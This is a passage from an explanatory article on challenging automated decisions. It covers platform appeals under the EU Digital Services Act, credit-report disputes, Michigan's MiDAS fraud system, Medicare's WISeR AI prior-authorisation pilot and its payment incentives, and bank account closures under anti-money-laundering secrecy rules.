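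In the second half of 2025, platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, according to Maynard's calculation from the platforms' own reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions users complained about, YouTube 9.6% and the retailer SHEIN 93.5%. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. The totals don't show whether YouTube's rate is lower than TikTok's because its original decisions were more accurate, the complaints it received were weaker, or it reviewed them less generously.

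Very few people go on to an independent body. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes sent to these bodies in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that ended in a decision.

Platforms may lose many such appeals for reasons unrelated to the merits. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from one of these bodies, covers 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform never sent the disputed content, so the centre found for the user by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. Counting the defaults as disagreements would raise that figure to 88%.

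A default decision may do little for the user, because the centre's decisions aren't binding and platforms don't consistently report whether they comply. People whose accounts were suspended fared worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but the centre received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in about a third of those.

Official data can't show whether people who appeal do better against automated decisions than against human moderators' decisions. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the EU's database of decisions, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025).

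### Credit-report disputes

Our loan applicant's best formal remedy is to dispute the wrong card limit with the credit reporting agency. The most useful official evidence on such disputes is old, but it largely avoids the selection problem because it includes people who would never have complained on their own. In a 2012 study, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers check their reports from the three national agencies with a researcher's help. About a quarter found an error that might have affected their credit, and roughly four in five of those who filed a dispute got a report changed. Thirteen percent of all participants ended up with a different credit score.

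Dispute handling is heavily automated. A CFPB report from the same year found that agencies passed about 85% of disputed items to the company that had supplied the data, usually as a short code and without the consumer's documents. The agencies later added a way to forward documents. If they send only a code, the card company's software may check the disputed $2,000 limit against the company's own file, which contains the same error, and confirm the limit as correct.

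In 2022 the CFPB reported that the three major credit reporting agencies had provided relief in fewer than 2% of the complaints it sent them in 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The drop must mainly reflect how the agencies handled complaints or which complaints they received, because credit files can't have become so much more accurate in two years.

### Why people do not appeal

Some people choose not to appeal because the decision was right or they have found another treatment or lender. People seem more likely to appeal when the stakes are higher, since patients denied admission to a long-term care hospital appealed three times as often as Medicare Advantage patients overall. But barriers also stop people with good cases from appealing.

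Many people don't know that they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, about half of insured American adults were unsure whether they had a legal right to appeal a denial, and about a tenth thought they didn't. The Appeals Centre has warned that European platforms do little to tell users about independent dispute bodies (MLex, *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds*, 2025).

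Appeals also take time, and some people can't wait. In the inspector general's review, an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. KFF notes that many of these patients pay a daily charge while they stay in hospital, so an appeal can be expensive even when filing it is free. The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average, a long time for someone who earns a living from a suspended account. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, describes a cancer patient in Indiana who lost her benefits when an automated system cut her off for missing an appointment while she was in hospital, and who died the day before she won her appeal.

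Deadlines exclude people who discover the problem late. The Appeals Centre accepts disputes only about decisions made in the previous six months, which is generous compared with the 30 days Michigan gave people accused of benefit fraud.

Fear is the hardest barrier to measure. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can temporarily stop handling complaints from someone who repeatedly files clearly unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in six months, more than 1.5 million of them at YouTube. This stops some abuse, but it also gives users with uncertain cases a reason to hold back, and no figures show how many people it deters.

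An adviser can help turn a complaint into a successful challenge. The Contrarian describes a father in Texas who was living in his car with his daughter when the state's automated system denied them food and medical benefits. He called repeatedly but could not reach anyone who could explain the decision. Legal aid lawyers later found that the system had wrongly denied thousands of people. Medicare patients are better placed than most, because a doctor who knows the case and has the records can appeal for them.

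### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. The agency used it to compare claims with employers' records and accuse people of fraud when the two didn't match. For nearly two years, this could happen without an employee looking at the case.

The accused had a right to notice and a right to appeal. A federal appeals court described how this worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the claimants' allegations as true at that stage of the case:

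1. The software sometimes spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks. Someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have done both at once.
2. It sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using after their benefits ended. The questions asked whether they had intentionally given false information, without explaining what the agency suspected.
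3. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software treated this as grounds for finding fraud.
4. A further notice gave them 30 days to appeal. Many first learned of the accusation after that, when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, plus interest.

An audit of about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone found that 93% of its fraud flags were wrong, according to The Contrarian. When the agency had finished reviewing all 40,000 or so such cases, the figure was 85%. It also reviewed some 22,600 cases in which staff had taken part and found that 44% of those were wrong, so staff involvement clearly wasn't enough to prevent errors. The gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped, because the cases may have differed in other ways.

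These reviews found the errors because someone checked the cases without waiting for appeals. The agency could have taken the lack of replies as a warning. When thousands of people accused of fraud don't respond, it is at least as likely that they never saw the message as that they are all guilty.

Appealing in time didn't always prevent the harm. Grant Bauserman protested the accusation against him, but the agency took his tax refunds before it withdrew the finding. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages over such due process violations. The state then settled the case for $20 million, about seven years after it stopped the automatic findings.

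### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. Since January 2026, it has tested a version called WISeR in six states, for services such as steroid injections for back pain. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, hired six technology companies to review requests using artificial intelligence. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) lets doctors either ask for approval first or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

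The companies earn a share of the savings from requests and claims they deny. EFF, a digital rights group that has sued CMS for records about the programme, says the share is up to 20%. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, gives 25% and reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

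CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several protections against this. A company gets nothing for a denial that it or an appeal later reverses. It can earn only one payment per patient for each service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and it bears the cost of reviewing each resubmission. CMS audits the companies and lowers their pay if they are slow or inaccurate. But the penalty for a low quality score is only 5–10% of the payment, according to records that EFF obtained.

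A simplified example shows how much depends on appeals. Two companies each receive 1,000 requests, 200 of which fail Medicare's criteria, and a company earns $200 for each correct denial. One company, which is careless, also denies 100 valid requests, and doctors get 30 of those denials reversed.

| | Accurate company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Correct denials | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong denials | 0 | 100 |
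| Wrong denials reversed | 0 | 30 |
| Denials that earn a payment | 200 | 270 |
| Payment for each, after a 10% penalty for the careless company | $200 | $180 |
| Total | $40,000 | $48,600 |

The careless company earns more unless doctors overturn at least about 78% of its wrong denials. Unlimited resubmissions may well push the overturn rate that high, and the example ignores the cost of handling them. CMS can also withhold a company's pay or remove it from the programme. But under the payment formula alone, accuracy is the most profitable choice only if doctors and patients challenge most of the errors.

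WISeR requires a licensed clinician to confirm every denial, and doctors who resubmit a request can ask to discuss it with another clinician. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports critics' objection that busy clinicians will defer to the software. CMS's payment document doesn't mention a minimum time for each review. EFF notes that little is known about the software, so outsiders can't yet check how often clinicians disagree with it.

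The clearest result so far is that patients are getting fewer of these services. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, use of the steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level and use of the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Some of the fall may come from doctors who stopped ordering the services, in which case there is no denial to appeal.

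The records show a troubled start. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS says companies should answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Another company, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software wasn't ready and that the company would approve every request until it was.

According to a report from the Office of Sen. Cantwell, the University of Washington's medical system said that standard approvals had gone from taking 3 days to taking 15 to 20. These accounts come mostly from critics and from the first few months, and delays are weak evidence of whether the final decisions were right.

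CMS officials defend the aim and the safeguards. One told reporters that paying for clinically inappropriate care is "just not something we should accept", according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The agency has begun exempting doctors whose requests it approves at least 90% of the time, although National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) cites early data in which only 62% of first requests in Texas were approved. EFF's records indicate that CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan, but Virtix told Healthcare Dive that it hadn't received one.

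The savings could come from cutting wasteful care, necessary care or both. CMS could find out by having independent doctors examine a random sample of WISeR denials, as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage. As of June 2026, CMS had not released comprehensive data on the programme, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026).

### When the law keeps reasons secret

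Suppose a bank's automated compliance system flags our market stallholder's cash deposits, and the bank closes the account. Its letter says only that it has "reviewed the relationship". The stallholder can no longer pay suppliers and doesn't know what to dispute.

The law may prevent the bank from saying more. In the United States, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the authorities must not tell the people involved that it has done so. The rule protects the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying facts, so a bank could still ask the stallholder where the cash came from. In the United Kingdom, tipping off a customer can be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and EU law has a similar ban. Staff who are unsure what they may say have good reason to say nothing, because silence carries no penalty.

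Colorado's new rights to notice and human review don't fill the gap. The bill the General Assembly passed this year, in the text the Senate amended on 6 May, excludes activities relating to technology for anti-money-laundering controls, sanctions compliance and fraud prevention. (It also excludes content moderation, so a suspended social media user in Denver has no equivalent of the European complaint right under the Act.) The fraud exclusion is the most worrying because the phrase "activities relating to" is loose. A lender could argue that it covers a refusal based on a fraud score, even if the score was high only because the applicant had recently moved house. The applicant would still get reasons under Regulation B, but that duty applies to credit and wouldn't help someone whose ordinary bank account was closed.

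The case for some secrecy is strong. A launderer who learns that deposits just under the reporting limit raised an alert can change the amounts, and one who learns of an investigation can move the money abroad. Publishing detailed rules would help launderers more than it would help the stallholder.

But that doesn't justify keeping everything secret. If the bank has confused a customer with a sanctioned person of the same name, telling the customer lets them prove who they are, and a real target can't change their date of birth in response. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion credit report flagged his name as a possible match with a US sanctions list. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Ramirez could challenge the match because the dealer told him about it. The lawsuit that followed covered 8,185 people with similar alerts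 in their TransUnion files, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could claim damages.

A bank could also keep an alert secret from the customer but show it to an independent reviewer, who could compare it with the customer's evidence and overturn the closure without revealing whether the bank had made a report. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can already consider a bank's evidence in confidence. The customer would have to trust the reviewer, but someone outside the bank would at least check whether it had the right person.

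A customer's options depend on the country. An American can complain to the bank and then to its regulator, and can order a report from the agencies that keep records of closed accounts. If another bank refuses to open an account because of an error in that report, the customer can dispute the error. In Britain, the customer can go to the ombudsman. British banks must also generally give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing accounts opened since late April 2026, with exceptions for suspected crime. People living legally in the EU have a right to a basic payment account, though a bank can refuse one if opening it would breach money-laundering rules.

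In all these places, the stallholder should send the bank evidence such as a market licence, sales records and tax returns, without waiting for an explanation. This works if the bank was worried about the cash. If the cause was a payment from a customer under police investigation, the stallholder has no way of guessing that, and the sales records may not address it.
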